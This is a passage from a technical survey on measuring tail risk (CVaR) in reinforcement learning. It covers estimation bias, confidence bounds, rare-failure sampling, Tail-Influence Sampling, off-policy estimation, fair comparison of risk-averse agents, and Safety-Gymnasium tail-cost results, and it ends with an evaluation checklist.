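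| Mean | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR(0.1) | 3.7 | 370 | 18 | 1,800 |
| CVaR(0.01) | 21 | 2,100 | 785 | 78,500 |

A distortion that spreads its weight more widely takes fewer episodes to estimate to a given precision. For normal returns with unit variance, the variance of the Wang(η) estimate from n episodes is (e^(η²) − 1)/(η²n), or 1.34/n at η = −0.75. The variance for the mean is 1/n, so Wang(−0.75) needs only about a third more episodes for the same precision.

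Heavy tails make CVaR estimates much less reliable, because one extreme return can change the average. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives error bounds for quantiles that hold for any tail, but its CVaR bounds require a light tail. In simulations with a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution and 3,250 samples, *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) finds that the usual CVaR(0.1) estimate sometimes takes extreme values. It proposes also computing CVaR on separate blocks of the data, then keeping the usual estimate if it lies in the middle range of the block estimates and otherwise pulling it back into that range. This protects against an unusual sample, but a designer worried about disasters should examine the extreme return before using a method that discounts it.

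A small sample can miss a rare failure entirely. A failure that occurs in 1 per cent of episodes has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 100 episodes, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If n episodes contain no failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. So about 300 episodes without a failure are needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent.

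### Confidence intervals and missing disasters

The bootstrap is the easiest way to compute a confidence interval for any of these estimates. The designer draws n returns with replacement from the n observed ones, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 per cent of the results.

The bootstrap works well when the tail contains many returns, but no resample can include a return worse than the worst one observed, so the interval cannot reflect a disaster that did not occur in the sampled episodes. With 100 episodes, the estimate of CVaR(0.01) is the lowest return, which is too high on average, and the whole bootstrap interval lies at or above it. For normal returns, the lowest of 100 falls below the true CVaR(0.01) only 32 per cent of the time, so an interval labelled 95 per cent contains the true value at most 32 per cent of the time.

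The designer can also use the bootstrap to estimate the bias and subtract it. According to *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024), Kim and Hardy did this for quantiles and CVaR in 2007, and Kim extended it to distortion risk measures in 2010. The corrected estimates still tend to understate risk, because the resamples lack extreme outcomes.

Resampling from a fitted distribution avoids this limit but requires an assumption about the tail. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop, Godin and Yu, 2021) fits a generalised Pareto tail to the observed values, corrects for the error that the choice of threshold introduces, and derives a confidence interval for CVaR. As in training, the fitted curve can't predict a disaster whose cause is separate from those behind the observed values.

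A guaranteed bound has to allow for unobserved returns, so it needs a known worst possible return. With 95 per cent probability, the true cumulative distribution function is nowhere more than ε = √(ln 20/(2n)) above the observed one. The designer can therefore compute the bound by moving a probability of ε from the best observed returns to the worst possible return and taking the CVaR of the result. (Keramati and colleagues' exploration bonus shifts probability in the opposite direction.) Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived bounds from this inequality, and *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) still calls them the state of the art. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows that these bounds can be written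 as the CVaR of a shifted distribution, the form used here.

With 1,000 episodes, ε is 0.039, so the bound for CVaR(0.1) gives 39 per cent of the weight to the worst possible return. For CVaR(0.01), the bound equals the worst possible return until n reaches about 15,000. An older bound by Brown does better in that case. *Simplification of Risk Averse POMDPs with Performance Guarantees* (2024) gives its margin as (b − a)√(5 ln(3/δ)/(αn)) for outcomes between a and b, where δ is the permitted chance of error. For continuous returns with δ = 0.05, the margin for CVaR(0.01) is 37 per cent of the range at 15,000 episodes. For CVaR(0.1) at 1,000 episodes, it is 45 per cent, slightly worse than the first bound. Both bounds are valid but too wide for most decisions, so a tight guarantee on an extreme tail requires very many episodes or a better way of choosing them.

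### Searching for rare failures

If the designer controls the test conditions, they can make dangerous ones appear more often than in real use. Greenberg and colleagues do this in training, and the importance weights they use there also make the method suitable for evaluation.

Suppose fog occurs on one delivery day in 500, and a robot crashes on 30 per cent of foggy days. A thousand ordinary test days would contain, on average, two foggy days and 0.6 crashes. The designer instead runs 500 episodes in fog and 500 in clear weather. Each foggy episode gets a weight of 0.002/0.5 = 0.004 and each clear one a weight of 0.998/0.5 = 1.996. To estimate CVaR, the designer sorts the returns as before and takes the weighted average of the lowest ones, stopping when their weights add up to a fraction α of the total.

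The 500 foggy episodes give an estimate of 0.06 per cent for fog's contribution to the crash rate, with a standard error of 0.004 percentage points. But if the 500 clear episodes contain no crash, the crash rate in clear weather could still be as high as 0.6 per cent, ten times fog's contribution. Oversampling a known danger makes the estimate of its risk more precise but leaves fewer episodes for finding unknown dangers. The method also requires knowing how common fog is. If fog is twice as common as assumed, its contribution to the crash rate is twice as large.

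Splitting needs only an intermediate event that usually comes before a failure, not a list of dangerous conditions. Suppose one episode in 100 leads to a near miss and one near miss in 50 becomes a crash, so one episode in 5,000 ends in a crash. A thousand complete episodes have an 82 per cent chance of containing no crash, but they should contain about ten near misses. If the simulator can save its state, the designer can restart from each near miss 100 times with fresh randomness. These 1,000 continuations should produce about 20 crashes. The estimated crash rate is the fraction of episodes that reach a near miss multiplied by the fraction of continuations that crash.

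The splitting estimate's standard error is still about 40 per cent of the crash rate, even if all near misses are equally dangerous. Most of that error comes from having only ten near misses, and running more continuations from each one doesn't reduce this part. Splitting also doesn't improve the estimate of crashes that happen without a near miss.

A designer can also use an optimizer to search for conditions that make the policy fail. This is often the quickest way to find a fault to fix, but it doesn't give a failure rate unless the designer knows how likely the optimizer was to try each condition and how likely that condition is to occur in use.

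### Tail-Influence Sampling

In some simulators, the evaluator can query the outcome of any action in any state without playing an episode up to that point. Bourigault and colleagues work out how to allocate a fixed number of these queries to estimate a fixed policy's CVaR most accurately.

Their estimator fits the probabilities of rewards and next states for each state-action pair, then works backwards from the last step to compute the return distribution at the start. The evaluator can sample every pair equally or in proportion to how often the policy visits it, but neither rule accounts for which pairs affect the tail. In one of their examples, one pair gives a reward of 0 with probability 0.1 and 5/9 with probability 0.9, while every other pair gives 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. Each pair's reward has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/36, and the policy visits all pairs equally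 often. For CVaR(0.1), the threshold is 1/3, so only the first pair can give a reward below it. With ten pairs, the best allocation of samples gives a tenth of the mean squared error of equal sampling in large samples.

Tail-Influence Sampling (TIS) finds such pairs with a pilot:

1. Query every pair the same number of times and fit a provisional model.
2. Compute the model's return distribution at the start, and take its α-quantile as the threshold.
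3. For each pilot result, calculate how much it would change the expected shortfall at the start, summed over all the steps at which the policy might use that pair. Dividing by −α turns this into a change in CVaR.
4. Take the standard deviation of these changes for each pair. This is the pair's tail influence, σ.
5. Divide most of the remaining queries in proportion to σ, and spread a small share equally.
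6. Discard the pilot results and compute CVaR from the new ones.

The allocation rule in step 5 follows from the error formula. If pair g has influence σ_g and receives n_g queries, the mean squared error is approximately the sum of σ_g²/n_g. For two pairs with influences of 1 and 3 and N queries in total, an equal split gives an error of 20/N. Assigning one quarter of the queries to the first pair and three quarters to the second gives the minimum, 16/N.

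Bourigault and colleagues prove that TIS reaches the best possible error as the budget grows, even when the pilot counts toward that budget. The proof requires a finite table of states and a threshold that does not move when the probabilities change slightly. In their example, where the CVaR is 0.3, returns below 0.5 have a total probability of 0.04, and returns of 0.5 or less have a total probability of 0.12. The CVaR level of 0.1 lies between these two totals, so small errors in the probabilities leave the threshold at 0.5.

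With a limited budget, the pilot is TIS's main weakness. If a pair's only bad outcome has a probability of 0.1, ten pilot queries miss it 35 per cent of the time, and TIS then gives that pair too few queries. In tests with ten pairs and 400 queries per pair, TIS's mean squared error was 0.16 times that of an equal split when one pair caused all the tail risk. It was 4.3 times that of an equal split when every pair had the same risk, because each pilot had a 36 per cent chance of missing the bad outcome.

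Anchored TIS addresses this by averaging the influence-based shares with shares based on how often the policy is expected to visit each pair under the pilot model. Each pair then gets at least half the share that either rule alone would give it, and in the limit the mean squared error is at most twice the best possible. In the same two tests, Anchored TIS had 0.27 and 1.5 times the error of an equal split.

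### Results on CliffWalking and language-model reviews

The main benchmark is a slippery version of CliffWalking, in which each move has a two-thirds chance of going sideways. A fall costs 100 points and sends the agent back to the start, and every other step costs 1 point until it reaches the goal. The policy walks right beside the cliff for up to 20 steps. Its true CVaR(0.1) is −813 points, the equivalent of about eight falls. All methods had a budget of 59,600 transitions, which is 400 for each of the 149 state-action pairs or 2,980 complete episodes. These are the typical errors over 500 repetitions, converted to points:

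| Method | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal queries | 46.6 |
| Complete episodes | 8.9 |
| Queries by estimated visits | 5.6 |
| Queries by influence on the mean | 4.8 |
| Anchored TIS | 4.7 |
| TIS | 4.3 |

TIS has a mean squared error 76 per cent lower than complete episodes and 41 per cent lower than querying by visits. Much of the first gain doesn't depend on tail influence, since querying by visits already has an error 60 per cent lower than complete episodes. Bourigault and colleagues attribute most of the gains to reusing each pair's results at every step where the pair occurs. With only 50 queries per pair, TIS was no better than querying by influence on the mean.

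Another test applied the method to language models that answer a question and then review their own answer several times. The state is the latest answer and the model's stated confidence. The prompts leave out the earlier history, so an evaluator can construct any of them directly. On multiple-choice questions with six calls per run, plain TIS did worse than an equal split for two of six models. Anchored TIS's error was 0.06 to 0.09 times the equal split's for all six.

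On financial calculations, with six calls per run and the largest budget, anchored TIS had 2.4 to 3.4 times less error than complete runs for Phi-4-mini, but about twice as much for Qwen3-4B, which gave nearly the same answer every time. The experiments drew responses from stored probabilities rather than making live calls, so they measure savings in queries, not money.

A tail-specific score is unnecessary if anything short of a perfect return is rarer than α. The worst fraction α then contains every imperfect episode and some perfect ones, so that

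CVaR_α = (mean − (1 − α)x*)/α

where x* is the highest possible return. With x* = 1, a mean of 0.98 and α = 0.1, CVaR is 0.8. In this situation CVaR rises and falls exactly with the mean, and an allocation designed for the mean is just as good and easier to learn. Bourigault and colleagues use the pilot to measure how far the two allocations differ. A rule based on this distance picked the better allocation, or one that was not measurably worse, in 141 of 148 cases.

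TIS won't work for most of the agents in the earlier sections. A real robot can't be placed in an arbitrary state thousands of times, and an Atari game has too many screens for a table. TIS suits small simulators, such as inventory models, and workflows with a limited set of prompts.

### Estimating the tail from logged data

Sometimes the designer can't run the new policy and has only episodes recorded under an old one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, estimate the new policy's whole return distribution from those episodes. CVaR or any other distorted expectation can then be computed from that estimate.

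Importance sampling weights each recorded episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy than under the old one. The estimated probability of a return of t or less is the total weight of the episodes with such returns, divided by n. This estimate is unbiased, but long episodes are again a problem. If the new policy is deterministic and the old one chooses the same action on 95 per cent of steps, a 200-step episode has a non-zero weight only if the actions match on every step, which happens about once in 28,500 episodes.

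The weights seldom add up to exactly n, so the estimate depends on which tail the designer counts. For low returns, adding up the weights of the bad episodes involves few terms and little noise, while subtracting the good episodes' total weight from 1 adds noise from the entire log. Huang and colleagues recommend the second method for risk-averse measures of reward, but this contradicts their variance formula. Their cliff experiment, which uses costs, also supports counting the bad tail directly.

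A second approach fits a model of the environment to the log and computes the new policy's return distribution from the model. This avoids the weights but carries over any error in the model. The doubly robust estimator of Huang and colleagues combines the two. It starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted data only to correct it:

F̂ₛ(t) = F̄ₛ(t) + w [F̂ₛ′((t − r)/γ) − F̄ₛ,ₐ(t)]

Here F̄ is the model's cumulative distribution function, w is the weight for the recorded action a, and r and s′ are the recorded reward and next state.

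In a one-step task where the old policy chose action A half the time and the new policy always chooses it, each recorded A has a weight of 2. A leads to a bad return with probability 0.10, but the model predicts 0.08. If 60 of 100 recorded episodes happen to contain A and six of those end badly, importance sampling estimates the probability as 2 × 6/100 = 0.12. The doubly robust estimate is 0.08 + 2 × (6 − 60 × 0.08)/100 = 0.104. The doubly robust method removes most of the error due to the old policy's choices, but not the noise in the rewards and transitions.

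Huang and colleagues tested the estimators on a cliff task and a simulator of diabetes treatment, both with 200 steps. The doubly robust versions beat importance sampling throughout, although the model alone was sometimes better with very little data. On the cliff task, the model estimated the low-cost tail well and the high-cost tail poorly, so a designer shouldn't rely on a fitted model alone for CVaR. The old policy in these tests mixed the new policy with random actions, which guarantees that the log covers everything the new policy might do.

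In practice, the log may not meet the requirements of importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator. Both need the old policy's action probabilities, and the old policy must have had some chance of taking each action that the new policy might take. The recorded state must also contain everything that influenced both the old policy's choice and the outcome. If doctors gave a treatment mainly to patients who looked strong, and the log doesn't record how they looked, the treatment will seem safer than it is.

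Small errors in the estimated distribution can also cause large errors in CVaR. If the estimated distribution function is wrong by at most ε, CVaR(α) can be wrong by up to ε/α times the range of returns. An error of 0.02 can shift CVaR(0.1) by a fifth of the range and CVaR(0.01) by the whole range.

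## Comparing agents on tail performance

A better network, longer training or a lucky training run can raise an agent's CVaR score, so a good score doesn't show that the agent is risk-averse. To attribute a good score to the distortion, a designer has to compare the agent with an otherwise identical risk-neutral one and test both in the same way.

### The risk-neutral baseline

The closest baseline is the same agent with h(v) = v, given the same training steps and the same amount of tuning. It is also worth adding the strongest risk-neutral agent available. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) did this for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. Its own method, 1R2R, is risk-averse, and so are the earlier CODAC and ORAAC. RAMBO is risk-neutral. Scores run roughly from 0 to 100:

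| Agent | Currency trading, mean | Currency trading, CVaR(0.1) | HIV treatment, mean | HIV treatment, CVaR(0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 78.8 | 64.0 | 73.5 | 53.9 |
| CODAC | 74.0 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 26.7 |
| ORAAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.6 | 0.5 |
| RAMBO (neutral) | 99.6 | 28.7 | 73.3 | 52.5 |

In currency trading, 1R2R gives up 21 points of mean return and gains 35 in the tail, the kind of trade-off a risk-averse agent should make. On the HIV task, the risk-neutral agent RAMBO does almost as well as 1R2R both in the tail and on average, so 1R2R's strong results there are weak evidence for the benefit of risk aversion.

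Comparisons of tail performance should also report the mean. In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) first tested their risk-averse agent on a simulated car that may incur a penalty of 25 at each step above a speed limit. The risk-neutral agent drove as fast as it could, with a mean return of 79.8 and a CVaR(0.1) of 15.6. The risk-averse agent stayed below the limit and scored 48.0 on both measures.

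Their results for a walking robot are harder to interpret. On one dataset, the risk-averse agent O-RAAC had a CVaR(0.1) of 751 and a mean of 1,282, while its risk-neutral counterpart had a CVaR(0.1) of 31 and a mean of 308. The neutral agent did worse even on the mean, which was its own objective, so the gap in CVaR reflects better learning as well as caution.

### Levels and discounting

The agent trained on CVaR(0.1) doesn't always achieve the best CVaR(0.1), so the obvious rule of testing an agent at the level α it trained on need not always apply. On both datasets for the HalfCheetah robot, Armengol Urpí and colleagues got a better CVaR(0.1) by training at α = 0.25 than at 0.1 (252 against 214, and 695 against 595), while training at 0.1 did better on the other four datasets. A designer may train at a milder level than the test level, but must choose the test level before seeing the results.

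An agent with a dynamic objective has no matching test level. 1R2R applies a CVaR with α between 0.5 and 0.9 at every step, which makes it much more cautious than applying the same CVaR once would. *One Risk to Rule Them All* therefore tests it on the static CVaR(0.1) of whole episodes.

Plotting CVaR at many levels avoids having to choose one. Moghimi and Ku do this in their actor-critic paper, from α = 0.1 to α = 1, where CVaR is the mean. In a trading task, they trained two agents for CVaR(0.2), one with a static objective and one that applied the risk measure at each step. The agents had nearly the same score at that level, but the rest of the curve showed that the static agent earned more on average.

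Discounting can also reverse a comparison between agents. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 20 at step 10 counts as 18, and a loss of 60 at step 500 counts as 0.4. The discounted score measures whether the agent achieved its training objective, while the undiscounted score measures what its user will experience, so a table that mixes the two can't be used to compare agents.

### Choosing a policy and scoring it on different episodes

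Suppose an agent loses 100 in one episode out of ten on average and otherwise gets 0, so its CVaR(0.1) is −100. A test with 20 episodes estimates this by averaging the two worst returns. There is a 12 per cent chance that none of the 20 episodes contains a loss, in which case the estimate is 0.

Suppose the designer saves 20 versions of the policy during training, all equally bad, tests each one on 20 episodes and keeps the best. The probability that at least one version gets a perfect score is about 93 per cent. If the designer reports that score, the agent looks completely safe. A fresh test on 100 episodes would give −88 on average, which is still slightly better than the true value but exposes the problem.

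Armengol Urpí and colleagues handled this correctly by using separate episodes to select and test policies. At regular intervals during training, they ran 20 episodes and kept the policy with the best CVaR, which they then tested on 100 new episodes. They trained each agent five times. Noise in the 20-episode checks may have led them to pick a mediocre policy, but it didn't inflate the reported score. However, each check required 20 trial runs, and O-RAAC is meant for settings where such runs are too dangerous. Keeping the policy with the best CVaR is also a form of risk-averse training, so a risk-neutral baseline needs the same selection rule.

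*One Risk to Rule Them All* averages results over the last ten iterations of training, which avoids choosing a stopping point, and over five training runs. Each CVaR(0.1) comes from the worst two of 20 episodes. (The plots for the HIV task use 200 episodes per iteration.) Averaging reduces the noise but leaves the small-sample bias, which can change a ranking. The agent that loses 100 in a tenth of its episodes would score −74 on average in such a test and seem better than an agent that always returns −80, although its true CVaR(0.1) is 20 points worse.

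Tuning creates the same selection problem. The paper tries six settings of 1R2R on each dataset and keeps the one with the best online performance. It tunes the other agents on online performance too, which makes the comparison fairer. But if the final scores come from the same runs used to choose the settings, every agent's score is too high, and the agent with the most settings tried gains the most.

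### Pooling episodes or averaging over training runs

With several training runs, the designer can compute CVaR for each trained agent and average the results, or pool all the episodes and compute it once. If every agent contributes the same number of episodes, the pooled CVaR is never higher than the average.

This follows from the threshold form of CVaR, which takes the highest value over all thresholds. For any single threshold, the value for the pool is the average of the agents' values. But the pool has to use one threshold for everybody, while each agent's own CVaR uses the threshold that is best for that agent. The same holds for every concave distortion, since each is a mixture of CVaRs. (For costs the inequality is reversed, and pooling gives the higher figure.)

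The average of the agents' CVaRs can differ greatly from the CVaR of their pooled episodes. Suppose four of five agents always return 10, and the fifth returns −100 in half its episodes and 10 in the rest. CVaR(0.1) is 10 for each of the first four agents and −100 for the fifth, so the average is −12. But exactly a tenth of the pooled episodes return −100, so the pooled CVaR(0.1) is −100.

A designer who will test a trained agent before using it should look at the average and, even more, at the five separate values, because a bad agent will fail the test and the designer will train another. Someone who will train an agent once and use it untested faces the pooled risk, which includes the chance that training turns out badly. Five runs give only a rough estimate of that risk, however many episodes each one contributes. If one of the five runs fails, the 95 per cent confidence interval for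 the failure rate of training is about 0.5 to 72 per cent.

Pooling is also the wrong cure for small samples. Within one agent it removes bias, but across agents it changes the question.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* averages its scores over five runs but pools all the episodes in its plots of the returns, so readers can't recover the scores from the plots. For example, a version of 1R2R without the risk-averse step had a CVaR(0.1) of 41.2 on the HIV task, with a standard deviation of 21.9 across runs, and some of its training runs had become unstable. Four runs near 51 and one near 0 would produce these figures. The worst tenth of the pooled episodes would then all come from the failed run, and the pooled CVaR would be close to 0.

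### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The number of episodes that actually fall in the tail varies enormously between studies:

| Study | Training runs | Test episodes per run | Level | Episodes in the tail per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armengol Urpí and colleagues, robots | 5 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| *One Risk to Rule Them All* | 5 | 20, at each of ten iterations | 0.1 | 2 per iteration |
| McCarthy and colleagues, navigation | 10 | 100 | 0.5 and 0.25 | 50 and 25 |
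| Moghimi and Ku, trading | 5 | 10,000 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Rawat, warehouse | 10 | 50,000 | 0.05 | 2,500 |

In the last two rows, the noise within a run is small, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having few training runs. Both of Rawat's learned policies use the same trained network, so the designer can also take the difference between them within each run, which cancels much of the variation between runs.

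Several recent studies compare each agent with an otherwise identical risk-neutral one, and the results vary. Moghimi and Ku trained agents for HIV treatment to maximize a combination of the mean and CVaR(0.1), with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. When the agents could interact with the simulator, the combined objective raised the CVaR(0.1) of one actor-critic method from 10.8 to 16.2, a gain of less than one standard error with five runs. A different learning algorithm with the same objective reached 53.8, so the choice of algorithm mattered far more than the choice of risk measure. When agents learned from a fixed dataset, the combined objective raised another method's CVaR(0.1) from 37.3 to 43.7, about five standard errors, and its mean from 71.8 to 76.0.

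Their portfolio experiment is better designed to show risk aversion. The agents divide money between US shares, gold and cash. They are trained on the first 80 per cent of twenty years of prices and tested on the rest. As the weight on CVaR(0.2) rose from 0 to 1 in five steps, the CVaR(0.2) in the test period rose at every step, from 0.9 to 33.2, while the mean fell from 99.2 to 87.4. This trend is more convincing than any single score because better learning alone would be unlikely to produce it.

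The size of the effect is much less certain. The final score is 33.2, with a standard deviation of 40.6 across runs. Each test episode covers 63 trading days from a random starting date, but four years contain only about 16 non-overlapping periods of that length. The worst fifth of episodes therefore reflects about three bad quarters, however many episodes the test draws.

A task with a known optimum shows how much agents can still improve. In *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the best possible CVaR(0.1) on one task is −18.50, and IQN and C51 both reached it in all six training runs. The paper separately reports the error in each critic's tail estimate, which was four times as large for IQN as for C51 (5.3 against 1.3). An agent can act optimally with an inaccurate tail estimate, as long as the errors don't change which action ranks first.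 *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) reports a count of catastrophic events alongside each policy's CVaR, because the count is easier to explain to someone who has to approve the agent.

### Tail costs in Safety-Gymnasium

Many agents in safety research maximize the mean return while keeping the mean cost per episode within a budget, rather than maximizing a distorted return. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) asked what happens in the worst tenth of episodes.

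They used Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. In its navigation tasks, a robot has to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards, and each violation adds 1 to the cost at that step. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the budget is 25. Tetteh and Fleming tested each trained policy on 100 episodes with new layouts, computed the undiscounted CVaR(0.1) of cost for each run, and averaged over runs. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR(0.1) is within the same budget of 25. These are the results for five standard algorithms, all of which constrain only the mean cost:

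| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | CVaR(0.1) of cost | Multiple of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
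| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

No policy comes close to being safe in the tail. But the paper's title fits only one of the nine results, CPO on PointGoal1, which is the only one with a mean cost within the budget, and that policy hardly does the task. The other eight exceed the budget on average, so they would also have failed an ordinary evaluation based on mean cost.

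A later experiment on PointPush1 gives a clearer case, with one agent having a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR(0.1) of 204. Costs can't be negative, so CVaR(0.1) can be at most ten times the mean, and practically all of this agent's cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes. The paper prints a ratio of 10.2, which must come from rounding.

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four families of stronger constraints, in 38 training runs with one seed per configuration:

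- A critic predicts whether the robot can still avoid violations, and the policy pursues reward only in states where it can.
- The remaining budget becomes part of the state, and a penalty replaces the reward once the budget is gone.
- The weight on cost follows a tail measure of the last ten training episodes. One version uses CVaR(0.1), which for ten episodes is just the single worst one.
- A critic learns 32 quantiles of the future cost for each state and action, and the policy pays a penalty for the average of the highest ones.

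All four families failed in the same way on PointGoal1. As the constraint got stronger, the return fell towards zero, but CVaR(0.1) stayed above about 130 and often rose. The third and fourth families also failed on PointButton1, with tail costs of 8 to 17 times the budget.

These failures seem to come from problems in training rather than a trade-off between reward and safety. The hazards in PointGoal1 don't move, so a robot that starts clear of them and stays still has a cost of zero. Policies with almost no return and a tail cost above 130 had not learned even to do that. Their failure is weak evidence about whether a safe and useful policy exists.

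### Success in locomotion

In Safety-Gymnasium's locomotion tasks, a robot runs and incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Tetteh and Fleming tested OQ-SAC, an agent they adapted from ORAC. OQ-SAC explores optimistically and has quantile critics for cost. It penalises the highest 4 of 16 cost quantiles, so it trains for CVaR(0.25) but is tested at 0.1.

| Robot | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC mean cost | OQ-SAC CVaR(0.1) | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR(0.1) |
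|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1,164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2,656 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2,909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1,617 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,273 | 6.8 |

OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every run on the first three robots and in four of five runs on Walker2d; the fifth run had a CVaR(0.1) of 28.3. On four navigation tasks it failed, as did the other agents. No agent's mean return on these tasks exceeded 8, and the tail costs ranged from 76 to 475.

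The quantile penalty wasn't the reason for the success. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised the mean cost (the average of all 16 quantiles) was also tail-safe in every run, as was a version without optimistic exploration. Ordinary SAC-Lagrangian became tail-safe on both robots when trained with a lower limit on the mean cost, 10 for HalfCheetah and 5 for Hopper, although with only one run each.

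A low mean cost can be enough to ensure tail safety. CVaR(0.1) is at most ten times the mean cost, so any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less is tail-safe under a budget of 25. OQ-SAC's mean costs are all below 2.5. These tasks are weak tests of risk aversion because the robot largely controls its own speed, and once it has learned to respect the limit, little risk from chance remains for a risk measure to reduce.

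### How far the explanation goes

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can control its tail performance when it reliably produces episodes that are both safe and high in return. OQ-SAC stayed within the budget in all 200 test episodes on HalfCheetah and 99.5 per cent of those on Walker2d, with high returns. But on PointButton1 only 7 per cent of its episodes were safe, and on PointGoal2 the safe ones had almost no return.

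Much of this association follows from the definition of tail safety. If the ten worst of 100 episodes have an average cost of 25 or less, at least one of them is within the budget, and so are the 90 better ones. At least 91 per cent of a tail-safe policy's episodes are therefore safe. To predict whether a tail is controllable, the designer would have to measure the share of safe episodes in an agent that isn't yet tail-safe, and then see whether further training makes it so.

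One experiment varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with a single training run for each number:

| Hazards | Return | Safe episodes | CVaR(0.1) of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one hazard, safe episodes are frequent and have high returns, but the tail still exceeds the budget. Every run used the same weight on cost, so a higher weight might have brought that agent within the budget. The result for two hazards fits no trend and may come from one bad training run.

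At least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task, so any difference between the two kinds of task could be the cause. Earlier results suggest that navigation tails can be controlled. McCarthy and colleagues trained ORAC on a version of PointGoal1 with 400 steps and a budget of 10, the same budget per step. At a training level of 0.25, ORAC's CVaR(0.25) was 10.0, equal to the budget, and its return was 32.8. SAC-Lagrangian had a CVaR(0.25) of 31.0 and a return of 35.1. The total cost of the worst tenth of episodes can't exceed that of the worst quarter, so ORAC's CVaR(0.1) was at most 25, or 2.5 times the budget. The best entry in Tetteh and Fleming's table is 4.4 times the budget. McCarthy and colleagues trained for five million steps instead of one million and used longer simulation steps, and either difference may have helped.

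The small number of runs matters more for the successes than for the failures. If training produces an unsafe policy 63 per cent of the time, three runs in a row will still be safe about 5 per cent of the time, so a method that usually fails can be safe on all three seeds. The differences in return on Hopper are also uncertain. The two simpler versions of OQ-SAC averaged 1,246 and 1,162 against 877 for the full one, with standard deviations of about 400 to 560. The navigation failures, however, are too large to be noise in the ten tail episodes, and they recur across many configurations.

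### A checklist for claims of risk aversion

1. Check the direction. The objective should put extra weight on low returns or high costs.
2. Look for a neutral twin with the same network, training steps, tuning and rule for choosing the final policy, and for a strong neutral agent of another kind.
3. Compare the means. If the averse agent also has the higher mean, the neutral one fell short of its own objective, and the gain in the tail may not come from caution.
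4. Find out when the authors fixed the test level, and whether they discounted the returns. Scores at several levels are better than one.
5. Multiply α by the number of test episodes per run. With two episodes in the tail, the score is rough and too optimistic, and averaging over runs doesn't remove the optimism.
6. Make sure that the episodes behind the final score played no part in choosing the policy or its settings.
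7. Ask for the score of every training run. If there is only one figure, find out whether it is an average or comes from pooled episodes.
8. See whether more caution in the objective improves the tail step by step and eventually costs some average return.
9. Check that the agent still does its task, since in many tasks an agent can buy a perfect tail by standing still.
10. Ask whether the test could have produced the disaster that the agent is supposed to avoid. If a simple penalty on the mean does just as well, the task is too easy to show what the distortion adds.
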